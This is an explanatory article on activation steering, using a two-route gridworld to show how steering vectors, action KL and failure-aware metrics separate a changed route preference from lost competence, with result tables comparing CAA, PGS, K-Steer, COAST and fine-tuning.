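# Activation steering and a trained policy's choice between equally successful behaviours

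## Trained policies, activations and steering vectors

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does by editing the numbers it computes internally while it runs, without changing its weights. Most work on the technique concerns language models, where researchers use it, for example, to make a model refuse more or fewer requests or flatter its users less. Researchers have also applied it to networks that guide agents through mazes, choose chess moves and control robots. These tasks often have several good solutions. An edit might move the network from one good solution to another, or it might only make the network worse at the task.

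Most of what follows uses one example, a three-by-three grid with a wall in the centre square. An agent starts in the middle square of the left column, and its goal is the middle square of the right column. It can pass above the wall (up, right, right, down) or below it (down, right, right, up). Both routes take four moves.

### What training leaves open

At every step the agent receives an observation, here its position on the grid. A policy is a trained network that turns an observation o into a probability for each action a, written π(a | o). If the policy gives "up" and "down" a probability of 0.5 each at the start square, the agent starts in each direction about half the time. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from start to finish.

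During training the agent also receives a reward at each step, say 1 for the move that enters the goal and 0 for every other move. The return from step t onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a four-move trip has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73, from the start square, while a trip that wastes two moves has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return, so this discount favours short trips over long ones.

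That reward does not favour the upper route over the lower. Both have a return of 0.73, and so does any mixture of the two. A decision problem can have several optimal policies, all with the same value (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Without discounting (γ = 1), even more behaviours tie. In Murphy's example of a short corridor, an agent in the middle square can step towards the goal or away from it without lowering its return, because it can always turn round and reach the goal later.

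The split between the routes then depends on things such as the initial weights and the trips the agent happened to make early in training. Some policies end up almost always taking one route. *DGPO* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning algorithms tend to pursue a single solution even where many equally good ones exist, and uses a maze with two equally efficient paths as an example. Other policies keep both routes. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained policies on a two-route gridworld and found that they took the upper route 43% of the time on average before any steering. That percentage measures a behavioural preference, which is how often a policy takes each of several successful options and implies nothing about desires.

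Rewards can also leave some of a language model's behaviour undetermined. The model's observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. If every correct answer to a mathematics problem receives a reward of 1, short and long correct answers receive the same reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training method that matched ordinary training on overall correctness while producing answers of all the lengths the experimenters had specified.

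### Layers, activations and memory

The simplest kind of policy network is feed-forward. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and replaces any negative result with zero:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

The first layer's input is the observation, and each later layer takes the previous layer's h. The last layer skips the step that removes negatives and produces one score per action. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The numbers in a layer's h are its activations. The network computes them afresh for each input, while its weights stay the same. A layer may have a few activations or many. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a layer with 32,768 activations in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

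In a feed-forward policy, the activations depend only on the current observation. The start square in the example is the branching observation, the input at which the two routes first require different actions. Whenever the agent stands there, the network computes the same activations, whether the agent then goes up or down. The two trips differ only afterwards, when an action is sampled from the policy's probabilities.

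In a network with memory, two visits to the same square can produce different activations, for instance if the agent met a signal on the way to only one of them. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from one step to the next, and Murphy describes this state as an implicit summary of past observations. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, attention lets the computation at each token draw on all earlier tokens. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) therefore takes its steering directions from the activations at the last token, which carry information from the whole preceding context. Frame stacking is a compromise that needs less computation. It gives a feed-forward network the last few observations together, so the network has no memory of anything earlier.

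### Adding a vector

A steering vector v is a fixed list of numbers, one for each activation in the chosen layer. To steer, one lets the network run up to that layer, replaces h with

h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. The strength α is a single number. Setting it to zero restores the original network, and a negative value pushes the opposite way. A policy whose weights stay fixed during all this is a frozen policy.

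The vector has to come from somewhere, and the common recipe is contrastive: collect activations from examples that show the wanted behaviour and from examples that show its opposite, and compare the two sets. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise in a single comparison. Their method, contrastive activation addition or CAA, has become the standard reference point:

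v = (mean activation on positive examples) − (mean activation on negative examples)

The two prompts in each of their pairs contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, one for the behaviour in question and one for its opposite. The subtraction should therefore cancel whatever the prompts share. The method relies on the empirical finding that many recognisable behaviours and concepts in language models correspond to roughly straight directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among them.

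A layer with only two activations is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that two observations from the upper route produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and that two from the lower route produce (1, 2) and (1, 4). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 3), so v = (3, −2). Suppose also that the activations at the start square are (2, 2). With α = 0.5 the edit changes them to

(2, 2) + 0.5 × (3, −2) = (3.5, 1)

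The effect on the agent depends on the weights that come next. In an example that ignores the other two moves, the score for "up" is 0.4 times the first activation and the score for "down" is 0.4 times the second. Before the edit, both scores are 0.8 and each action has probability 0.5. After the edit, the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, and the softmax gives "up" a probability of 0.73.

If only the final weights change, the same vector can have no effect on the choice. Say the score for "up" is now 0.2 times the first activation plus 0.3 times the second, and the score for "down" is a constant 1. Before steering, both scores are 1. After steering, the score for "up" is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the probabilities do not change. The vector still comes from the same difference between the two sets of examples. Activations can therefore differ clearly between two groups of examples along a direction that has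 no influence on the action.

The steering strength also matters. At α = 2 the edited activations would be (8, −2), but a layer that replaces negatives with zero never produces a −2, so the later weights receive an input unlike any in training. A similar effect may explain why Panickssery and colleagues saw the quality of a language model's free text fall at large multipliers, which led them to restrict the range.

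A fixed vector also makes the same change in every context. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes a major limitation of CAA, which is that the method ignores how much of the target behaviour a model already shows in a given context. In the grid, the edit adds (1.5, −1) at every square. With the first set of final weights, it raises the score for "up" at the start, as intended, but also in the top left corner, where the agent should turn right and a move up leads nowhere.

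### Measuring how far the policy moved

Values of α are not comparable between methods, because one method's vector may be much longer than another's or may act on a more sensitive layer. A fairer yardstick is the change in the policy's output. Action KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original action probabilities π and the steered ones π′:

KL(π ‖ π′) = Σ π(a | o) × ln[ π(a | o) / π′(a | o) ]

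The sum runs over the actions, and experimenters average the result over many observations. For the start square, where the edit moved the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.73, 0.27), it comes to

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.73) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.27) ≈ 0.12

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. For small edits, it is roughly proportional to the square of the steering strength α. Halving α to 0.25 gives "up" a probability of 0.62 and reduces the action KL to about 0.03, a quarter of the earlier figure. Poupart and colleagues use this relation to allow different methods the same amount of change before comparing them.

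Action KL measures how much an edit changes the policy's action probabilities, but not whether the change is desirable. An edit that changed the probabilities at the start square to (0.27, 0.73), favouring the lower route, would also have a KL of 0.12. So could an edit that made the agent occasionally walk into the wall. KL therefore has to be reported with counts of which route the agent took and whether it reached the goal.

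### Prompting, fine-tuning and built-in preferences

Prompting changes a network's input without editing its computation. It requires a network that accepts instructions, and the grid agent does not accept them. Where prompting and steering are both available, their effects can add up. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model, on questions about whether it would consent to being modified. The average probability of the consenting answer was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked for such answers, 0.83 with steering alone and 0.93 with both. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, however, adding the vector lowered the score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

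Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Steering is similar in effect, because adding αv to one layer shifts the input of the next by the constant αWv, which is the same as changing that layer's biases. Mini and colleagues accordingly describe their own edit as a custom bias term. Fine-tuning is also reversible, since one can subtract the old weights from the new, keep the difference and apply it at any strength, as Poupart and colleagues do with the fine-tuned policies in their comparisons.

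The remaining differences between steering and fine-tuning are mostly in computing time and storage. Panickssery and colleagues generated a CAA vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. CAA is faster because it only runs the network forwards and never computes gradients (the sensitivities of the output to each internal number). Policy gradient steering (PGS), proposed by Poupart and colleagues, does compute gradients. It averages the gradients of action log-probabilities, weighted by a temporary reward. PGS still stores far less than fine-tuning does, with 32 numbers in their gridworld compared with the 484 that fine-tuning changed.

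A third alternative is to train the policy with an extra input that specifies which behaviour to choose. Murphy writes such a goal-conditioned policy as π(a | s, g), where s is the state and g the goal. The grid agent could have an input for "above" or "below", with a training reward that depends on it, and anyone could then pick the route by setting the input. This is probably the most dependable method, but someone has to foresee the preference before training, whereas steering is meant for policies trained without such an input.

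The grid agent is such a policy. It learned to reach a goal, but its designers never specified a route, and it has no input for one. The question is whether adding a fixed vector to its activations can make it take the upper route more often while it still reaches the goal as reliably and in about as few moves. The edit might instead make it navigate worse, or barely change its behaviour.

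## What separates a changed preference from lost competence

An edit to the grid agent's activations can have four outcomes. It may have no effect, so that the agent takes each route about as often as before and still reaches the goal. It may redirect the agent, so that more trips succeed by the chosen route while the agent keeps most of its competence (how reliably and efficiently it reaches the goal). It may disrupt the agent, so that it fails more often or wanders, with no real increase in successful trips by the chosen route. Or it may have a mixed effect, with more successful trips by the chosen route but also more failures.

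### Why the share among successes misleads

Suppose the unedited policy runs for 1,000 episodes, each lasting from the start square until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. It takes the upper route 430 times and the lower route 570 times, and it always reaches the goal. An experimenter then tests four edits meant to favour the upper route, running each for another 1,000 episodes.

| Policy | Upper | Lower | Failed | Success rate | Upper share of all episodes | Upper share of successes | Outcome |
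|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 430 | 570 | 0 | 100% | 43% | 43% | |
| Edit A | 420 | 180 | 400 | 60% | 42% | 70% | disruption |
| Edit B | 820 | 160 | 20 | 98% | 82% | 84% | redirection |
| Edit C | 440 | 560 | 0 | 100% | 44% | 44% | no effect |
| Edit D | 620 | 180 | 200 | 80% | 62% | 78% | mixture |

Edit A raises the upper route's share of successes from 43% to 70%, but only because successes by the lower route fell from 570 to 180. Successes by the upper route also fell slightly, from 430 to 420. An edit could produce this result without changing the choice at the start square, for instance by making the agent stall in the bottom row until time runs out. Edit B raises the upper route's share of successes to 84%, with 390 more successes by that route than before the edit and only 20 failures overall. The upper route's share of all episodes clearly separates the two edits,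 at 42% for Edit A and 82% for Edit B.

Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. In *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework*, Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026) describe a trial that measures patients' quality of life after a year. Patients who died have no quality of life to measure, so the obvious comparison uses only the survivors. But if the treatment keeps some patients alive who would otherwise have died, the treated and untreated survivors are not comparable groups. A causal comparison has to be limited to the "always-survivors", who would live with or without the treatment.

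In the grid, the always-survivors are the episodes that would succeed with or without the edit. The unedited policy never failed, so for Edit A they are its 600 successes. The counts do not show which route those 600 would have taken without the edit. If all 400 failures would have taken the lower route, then 430 of the 600 would have taken the upper route, and the edit reduced that number by ten. If all 400 would have taken the upper route, then only 30 of the 600 would have done so, and the edit increased that number by 390 while making the other 400 episodes fail. The effect on the always-survivors could therefore lie anywhere between −2 and +65 percentage points. A simulator can narrow this down by running each episode twice with the same random numbers, once with the edit and once without.

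A simpler remedy is to record the agent's first move, which exists for failed episodes too. The success rate then splits into a part that depends on choice and a part that depends on competence:

success rate = p_up × s_up + p_down × s_down

Here p_up is the share of episodes that start upwards and s_up is the success rate among them, with p_down and s_down defined likewise. If 430 episodes under Edit A start upwards and 420 of them succeed, while 570 start downwards and 180 succeed, the overall success rate is 0.43 × 0.98 + 0.57 × 0.32 = 0.60. The choice has not changed, and the loss comes almost entirely from the lower route. The first move alone is not enough to identify the route, since an agent that steps up and then wanders about has not taken the upper route.

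An experimenter can also give failures their own value and average over all episodes. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) discusses the medical version, a composite outcome, and notes that its causal meaning is clear but that it mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome. In their gridworld, Poupart and colleagues score a success by the upper route as +1, a success by the lower route as −1 and a failure as r_fail, which the experimenter sets. With r_fail = 0, Edit A raises the average score from −0.14 to +0.24, because it turns many lower-route successes into failures and so replaces −1s with 0s. With r_fail = −1, Edit A scores −0.16, slightly worse than no edit. The two policies tie at r_fail = −0.95, so Edit A looks like an improvement unless a failure is scored almost as low as a success by the lower route.

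### Path length and action KL

An agent can reach the goal every time and still navigate badly, so path length, the number of moves per trip, should be reported with the success rate. Averaging path length over only the successful trips has the same weakness as the route share. If half of the trips take four moves and half take ten, the average is seven. An edit that makes all the ten-move trips fail lowers the average to four, and the agent appears more efficient. Counting each failed trip as if it had used the full time limit avoids this.

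Action KL helps interpret a null result such as Edit C. If the KL is near zero, the edit hardly changed the policy, and a greater strength might still work. If it is large but the route share has not moved, the edit changed the agent's actions but not its choice of route.

Redirection also requires a certain amount of KL. Raising the probability of "up" at the start square from 0.43 to 0.82 has a KL of 0.38 there. If nothing changes at the other three squares on the trip, the average over the four decisions is a little under 0.1. In one of their comparisons, Poupart and colleagues allow every method a budget of 0.1. They set the strength for a budget ε with the formula

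α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

where F is the Fisher matrix, computed from the gradients of the log-probabilities with respect to the activations. The number vᵀFv measures how sharply the policy responds to movement along the vector v. For the two-activation example in the previous section it is 1 at the start square, so a budget of 0.1 gives a strength of about 0.45. The formula is an approximation for small edits, and Poupart and colleagues advise reporting the KL actually reached alongside the change in behaviour, the task outcomes and the variation between random seeds.

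### Failures, both directions and random vectors

These examples suggest some minimum requirements for a steering experiment, the first of which is to report failures. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that strong fixed steering of movement speed reduced average task success from 71.37% to 1.8% in robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. An average over only the successful attempts would then leave out more than 98% of the attempts.

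The same vector should also work in both directions. If adding v makes the agent go up more often, subtracting it should make the agent go down more often, and neither change should cause extra failures. An edit that impairs the agent's ability to take the lower route, whether v is added or subtracted, would fail this test. So would an edit that favours "up" only because the policy tends to go up whenever something disturbs its activations. Poupart and colleagues therefore test both directions on the same held-out episodes, after choosing the strength on separate validation data.

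Results from language models are another reason to check the sign. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. Much of this unreliability came from biases towards particular answer tokens and positions, and simple changes to how the data were prepared did not remove it. A vector can have the opposite effect on some inputs and not on others, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls "anti-steerability". An average change of zero may therefore hide large shifts in both directions, so results for individual inputs or trained policies are worth reporting too.

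Comparing a steering vector with a random vector of equal length tests whether the direction matters. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors, each scaled to the length of the CAA vector. It subtracts the random vector's effect from the CAA vector's effect on each test item, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. With the original answer format, the result varied little across the five random vectors, from 4.84 to 5.06.

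"Equal size" can mean equal length or equal action KL. A random vector may point mostly along directions that don't affect later layers, so it makes sense to match KL as well, as Poupart and colleagues do in their football experiments.

A steering vector can outperform a random vector without being specific to its target. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with other directions of the same size in two language models. The Llama model responded selectively to the vector for its task, but the Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions. A stricter control for the grid would be a vector built for an unrelated behaviour.

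### When two options are equally successful

Both routes in the grid take four moves, so they count as equally successful. If the upper route took five moves, its return with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 would be 0.66, compared with 0.73 for the lower route, and training would favour the lower route. Without discounting, the returns would be equal. Whether an edit towards the upper route reduces competence therefore depends on the discount, even though the agent reaches the goal either way.

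Some researchers deal with this by setting a tolerance. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy near-optimal if its value is at least a chosen fraction of the best value. The five-move route just qualifies with a fraction of 0.9 and fails with 0.95. *DGPO* instead counts any policy as optimal if its total reward exceeds a fixed target. A target of 0.6 would include the five-move route and exclude a six-move route, whose return is 0.59. But on a larger grid where the shortest route takes ten moves, the best possible return is 0.39, so no policy would meet that target.

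A fractional tolerance adapts to the size of the grid, but it fails when returns are negative. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), every move gives a reward of −0.1 except the one that reaches the goal, which gives 1. Without discounting, a trip of 21 moves has a return of −1. If that is the shortest trip available, a threshold of 90% of the best return is −0.9, and even the best policy falls below it. Stating the tolerance in extra moves would be clearer in such a case.

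Two routes can have the same expected return but different success rates. Suppose an agent slips and fails one time in ten on a three-move shortcut. Its expected return is 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73, the same as for a safe four-move route. An edit that moves every trip from the safe route to the shortcut lowers the overall success rate from 100% to 90%, although the agent navigates as well as before. Measuring success separately for each route shows this, because the rates stay at 100% and 90% while the choice of route changes. Someone affected by the extra failures may still object to the edit, but those failures come from the choice of route, not from damage to the policy.

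An option that the base policy never takes is harder to classify. If the probability of "up" at the start square is 0.001, raising it to 0.82 gives a KL of 1.7, more than four times the figure for a policy that begins at 0.43. The agent may also have rarely visited the top row during training and never learned to navigate there, in which case it would get lost even if the edit worked perfectly at the start. Placing the unedited agent in the top left corner would show whether it can finish the trip. If it cannot, the upper route is not yet a successful option for this policy, and the edit would have to supply a missing skill as well as change a choice. In language models, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that vectors tended to generalise less well when the model did not normally show the desired behaviour, which is often when people would want to use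 them.

### Route, goal and style

The two routes in the grid lead to the same goal. An edit could also change which goal the agent pursues, or how it carries out a task while its goal and rough route stay the same, and these changes need different measurements.

To measure the choice of goal, Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then put them in mazes with two objects. For each pair of objects, they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached object A first, object B first, or neither within 200 steps. They then predicted these preferences from each agent's training history with a method called latent policy gradients. Counting the "neither" episodes prevents the selection effect described above. An agent with outcomes of 75, 25 and 0 and an agent with outcomes of 45, 15 and 40 both choose object A in 75%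 of the episodes where they reach either object, but the second agent is far less competent.

An edit that changes an agent's goal can lower its success rate without reducing its competence. Suppose an edit makes an agent trained to reach red crosses walk straight to a blue ring. It now fails every time by the training reward, but it still navigates well. Counting the episodes in which it reaches either object would distinguish this from lost competence. Even then, the edit may have changed where the network represents its goal to be, rather than which goal it pursues.

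Style is usually a matter of degree. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) study how high a robot arm holds an object while carrying it, which they call conceptually orthogonal to the task goal. Their style score is the average carrying height minus the unedited policy's median, divided by the spread of heights in that policy's successful attempts. The spread is about 22 mm on their two training tasks, so a score of 1 means carrying the object about 22 mm above the median. The average weights each moment by the horizontal distance the arm covers, so lifting the object and holding it still doesn't raise the score.

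In practice, style can affect success. In another set of robot experiments, *DiMaS* (2026) attributes a drop in success partly to loss of control and partly to speed itself, since a faster arm has less margin for grasping and placing an object. Some of the failures after such an edit might therefore occur with any controller moving at that speed.

Tcheng and Zhu turn the balance between style and success into a constrained objective. If τ is one attempt at the task and θ stands for the numbers they adjust, the objective is

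maximise over θ: E[ style(τ) | τ succeeds ]
subject to: P(τ succeeds) ≥ p_min

They set the floor p_min at 0.9. Their θ slightly changes the network's weights, but the same statement applies to a steering vector and its strength. Zahavy and colleagues had earlier used an objective of the same form, with diversity among a set of policies instead of style.

The first line is an average over successes only, the kind of measure that made Edit A look good. The floor on the success rate limits how much failures can inflate this average. In the grid, a policy that takes the upper route in 43% of episodes and fails in 10% of episodes, all on the lower route, has an upper share of 0.43 / 0.9, or 48%, among its successes. With a success rate of 60%, the same selection could raise the share to 72%. A floor of 0.9 therefore still allows a false gain, but a much smaller one. If no attempt succeeds, the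 average is undefined, and Tcheng and Zhu leave the style score blank.

One of their two training methods enforces the floor by adjusting the penalty for failure, λ. A successful attempt earns its style score, and a failed attempt earns −λ. The penalty starts at zero, rises after each round in which the success rate is below 0.9, and falls when it is above. At a success rate of 0.8, for example, λ increases by 0.05 per round. Poupart and colleagues' r_fail plays a similar role, but the experimenter has to choose its value in advance.

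### Is "preference" the right word?

A behavioural preference is only a measure of how often a policy chooses a behaviour. The 43% may reflect nothing more than the network's initial weights, which would not make it a preference in the ordinary sense. But the frequency is enough to distinguish a policy that rarely takes the lower route from one that often tries it and fails.

Brown and Young apply a more demanding standard. They ask whether an agent's choices fit together, in the sense that a single score for each object predicts all its pairwise choices:

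P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula implies that it chooses A over C 88% of the time. The agents faced 276 pairs made from 24 objects, and one score per object had to account for all of these comparisons. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. That is a good reason to speak of preferences in their mazes, although the percentage doesn't measure how well the scores predicted how much more often the agent would choose that object. The grid can't be tested this way, because two routes give only one comparison, and some pair of scores will always fit it.

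Even coherent choices would not show how an edit produces its effect. Shih and colleagues trained language models to keep track of a changing state and then edited the internal representation of that state. In two versions of the task, the edited model applied the next operation to the new state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. In the first version, a more conventional steering vector also produced the desired next state in 64% of new examples. But its change to the activations was more than twice as large, and at least 86% of that change (measured by squared length) lay outside the directions that carried the state. Shih and colleagues do not rule out that later layers convert one kind of change into the other. An edit that sends the grid agent along the upper route might similarly only raise the final score for "up", without altering anything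 the network uses to represent a route.

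## The two-route gridworld test

Poupart and colleagues ran the route experiment on a trained network, in the same grid as the running example. In a July 2026 preprint, they argue that existing steering methods cannot change which route such a policy takes, but that their method, PGS, can. They trained the policy only to reach the goal and introduced a preference between the routes afterwards.

The policy is a very small feed-forward network. The 484 numbers that fine-tuning changed are exactly the weights and biases of a network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 activations each and four outputs:

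(8 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 4 + 4) = 144 + 272 + 68 = 484

The eight inputs probably stand for the grid's eight open squares. The four outputs are the scores for moving up, down, left and right.

### Data and methods

Poupart and colleagues froze the policy, ran it for 20 episodes, discarded the failed trips and sorted the rest by route. The contrastive methods used trips by the wanted route as positive examples and trips by the other route as negative ones. Every step took the label of its trip, including the first step on the start square. They did not balance the two sets, so 20 typical trips would include about nine by the upper route and eleven by the lower.

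They repeated the fitting with five random seeds. They then followed the procedure described earlier, choosing the strengths on one set of episodes and testing both directions on another.

Poupart and colleagues compared CAA and PGS with two other steering methods, K-Steer and COAST, and with a random vector and ordinary fine-tuning. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced K-Steer, which trains a small classifier to recognise a behaviour from a network's activations. As the network runs, K-Steer moves the activations in the direction that most increases the classifier's score for the wanted behaviour, so the edit can differ between observations. COAST, a method for robot policies from *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the activations by a matrix that suppresses directions common to both sets of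 examples.

CAA, K-Steer, COAST and the random vector all act on the second hidden layer. PGS acts on both hidden layers.

### Results from 20 episodes

The table gives averages over the five seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Method | Chosen strength | Upper route, edit towards upper | Lower route, edit towards lower | Moves per trip, edit towards upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
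| No edit | – | 43% ± 6 | 57% ± 6 | 4.36 ± 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.23 ± 0.30 | 45% ± 6 | 57% ± 8 | 4.36 ± 0.07 |
| CAA | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 41% ± 7 | 52% ± 8 | 4.33 ± 0.08 |
| COAST | 0.23 ± 0.19 | 49% ± 2 | 51% ± 2 | 4.61 ± 0.25 |
| K-Steer | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 45% ± 6 | 56% ± 6 | 4.34 ± 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 86% ± 13 | 92% ± 5 | 4.59 ± 0.22 |
| PGS | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 82% ± 7 | 83% ± 7 | 4.54 ± 0.13 |

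The two columns of percentages come from opposite edits, so their sum is not a success rate. For PGS, the sum is 165%.

PGS raised the upper route's share by 39 percentage points, and the reversed vector raised the lower route's share by 26. Trips became about 4% longer. Fine-tuning had slightly larger effects in both directions and lengthened trips by a similar amount, but its results for the upper route varied more between seeds. With five seeds, the four-point gap between 82% and 86% is weak evidence of a real difference.

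CAA and K-Steer had almost no effect. They changed the upper route's share by two percentage points, in opposite directions, and did not change trip length. The random vector had just as little effect. Neither CAA nor K-Steer measurably damaged the policy, though contrastive methods are sometimes suspected of doing so. Both are comparable to Edit C in the earlier example.

COAST is a partial exception. It brought the agent close to an even split whether the edit was meant to favour the upper or the lower route, and it produced the longest trips in the table. The edit may have mostly shrunk the activations, which would bring the four scores closer together and make the agent choose more evenly between the routes and make more useless moves. This is a guess, but it fits the suppression of shared directions that Miao and colleagues describe.

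How well PGS works depends on how it is fitted. With 4, 8, 16, 20, 32 and 64 episodes, the upper route's share was 78%, 71%, 86%, 86%, 72% and 85%, so more data did not reliably help. The chosen strength may explain some of the variation. When Poupart and colleagues varied the learning rate, the settings that led to a strength of 0.5 all reached 86%, while those that led to 0.3 reached 72% and 69%.

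The share also varies from 78% to 86% depending on which layer the vector acts on. But the extra layer explains little of PGS's lead over the other methods. PGS still reached 81%, with 4.55 moves per trip, when it was restricted to the second hidden layer, where CAA acts.

### One trip per route

Poupart and colleagues repeated the comparison with only two trips to learn from, one by each route.

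| Method | Chosen strength | Upper route, edit towards upper | Lower route, edit towards lower | Moves per trip, edit towards upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 43% ± 6 | 57% ± 6 | 4.36 ± 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.23 ± 0.30 | 45% ± 6 | 57% ± 8 | 4.36 ± 0.07 |
| CAA | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 40% ± 7 | 55% ± 5 | 4.33 ± 0.08 |
| COAST | 0.23 ± 0.19 | 49% ± 2 | 51% ± 2 | 4.61 ± 0.25 |
| K-Steer | 0.24 ± 0.42 | 45% ± 6 | 59% ± 8 | 4.35 ± 0.07 |
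| Fine-tuning | 0.15 ± 0.09 | 78% ± 15 | 86% ± 11 | 4.53 ± 0.19 |
| PGS | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 82% ± 7 | 83% ± 8 | 4.51 ± 0.17 |

With less data, fine-tuning lost six to eight points and PGS lost none. CAA and K-Steer remained as ineffective as before, so a shortage of examples did not hold them back in the larger comparison. Poupart and colleagues say these two methods failed because the activations on the start square are the same for both routes.

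The COAST row matches the one in the first table to the last digit. A match is expected for the random vector, which does not depend on the examples, but COAST was fitted to different data for each table. If COAST's matrix kept almost nothing specific to either route, it would shrink all activations by the same factor regardless of the data, and the results would be identical. The match could also be a copying error.

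### Small strengths and what they may hide

The chosen strengths of CAA and K-Steer are small. In the first table, the spread of K-Steer's strength across seeds is as large as its average, so at least one seed probably ended up with an edit close to zero. Validation tends to choose the weakest edit available when no strength makes the agent take the wanted route more often and greater strengths make it fail. The method then has no effect in the test episodes, although it might have been harmful at a higher strength.

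For CAA and the random vector, some strength must be harmful. The second hidden layer feeds directly into the four action scores, so with final weights W and biases b the edited scores are

W(h + αv) + b = (Wh + b) + αWv

The edit adds the same four numbers, αWv, to the action scores on every square. Unless those numbers are all equal, a large enough α makes the action with the largest number nearly certain everywhere, or leaves only the tied actions if several share the largest number. An agent that always makes the same move cannot complete either route, since both require moves up, right and down, in different orders. The tables don't show whether CAA would redirect the agent at some lower strength.

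Experiments on language models also show that steering can be too weak or too strong. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) varied the strength of its edit from 0 to 0.5 in a small Llama model. Accuracy on commonsense and mathematics questions rose at first, then began to fall at 0.5. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing a strength as ad hoc tuning, which risks setting it too low or too high.

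Unlike in the gridworld experiment, Oozeer and colleagues set K-Steer's strength by searching for the largest value at which a language model still writes coherently. The search takes twelve steps over a range that typically runs from 0.1 to 1,024, and another language model judges coherence. The gridworld figures of 0.09 and 0.24 cannot be compared directly with theirs because the units depend on the network and the classifier. The equivalent for the grid would be the strongest edit at which the agent still reaches the goal, and the gridworld results provide little evidence about K-Steer at that strength.

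A sweep over steering strengths would settle the question by counting upper trips, lower trips and failures for each method at every strength, and reporting the action KL. The two route tables omit the KL, but the almost unchanged trip lengths suggest that CAA barely changed the policy.

### What the vector does on each square

For PGS, Poupart and colleagues also publish the action probabilities on all seven squares where the agent has to move. The figures below are averages over the five seeds for the vectors fitted to one trip per route. The probability of moving left rounds to zero on every square.

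| Square | Before: up / right / down | After: up / right / down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.42 / 0.03 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.07 / 0.19 |
| Top left | 0.08 / 0.91 / 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.90 / 0.00 |
| Top middle | 0.09 / 0.89 / 0.02 | 0.11 / 0.88 / 0.01 |
| Top right | 0.05 / 0.01 / 0.93 | 0.19 / 0.06 / 0.75 |
| Bottom left | 0.02 / 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Bottom middle | 0.08 / 0.90 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.89 / 0.01 |
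| Bottom right | 0.88 / 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.89 / 0.08 / 0.02 |

These probabilities agree with the route table. If a move into a wall or off the grid leaves the agent where it is, the unsteered policy should take about 4.33 moves per trip, close to the measured 4.36. The steered policy should take about 4.6, compared with a measured 4.51 ± 0.17. The extra moves are therefore mostly failed attempts to move past the edge of the grid, not detours.

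Nearly all of the increase comes from the top right square. The goal is one move down from there, but the edit raises the probability of "up" from 0.05 to 0.19 and lowers that of "down" from 0.93 to 0.75. An edit that only made the agent prefer the upper route would not change the probabilities for this last move.

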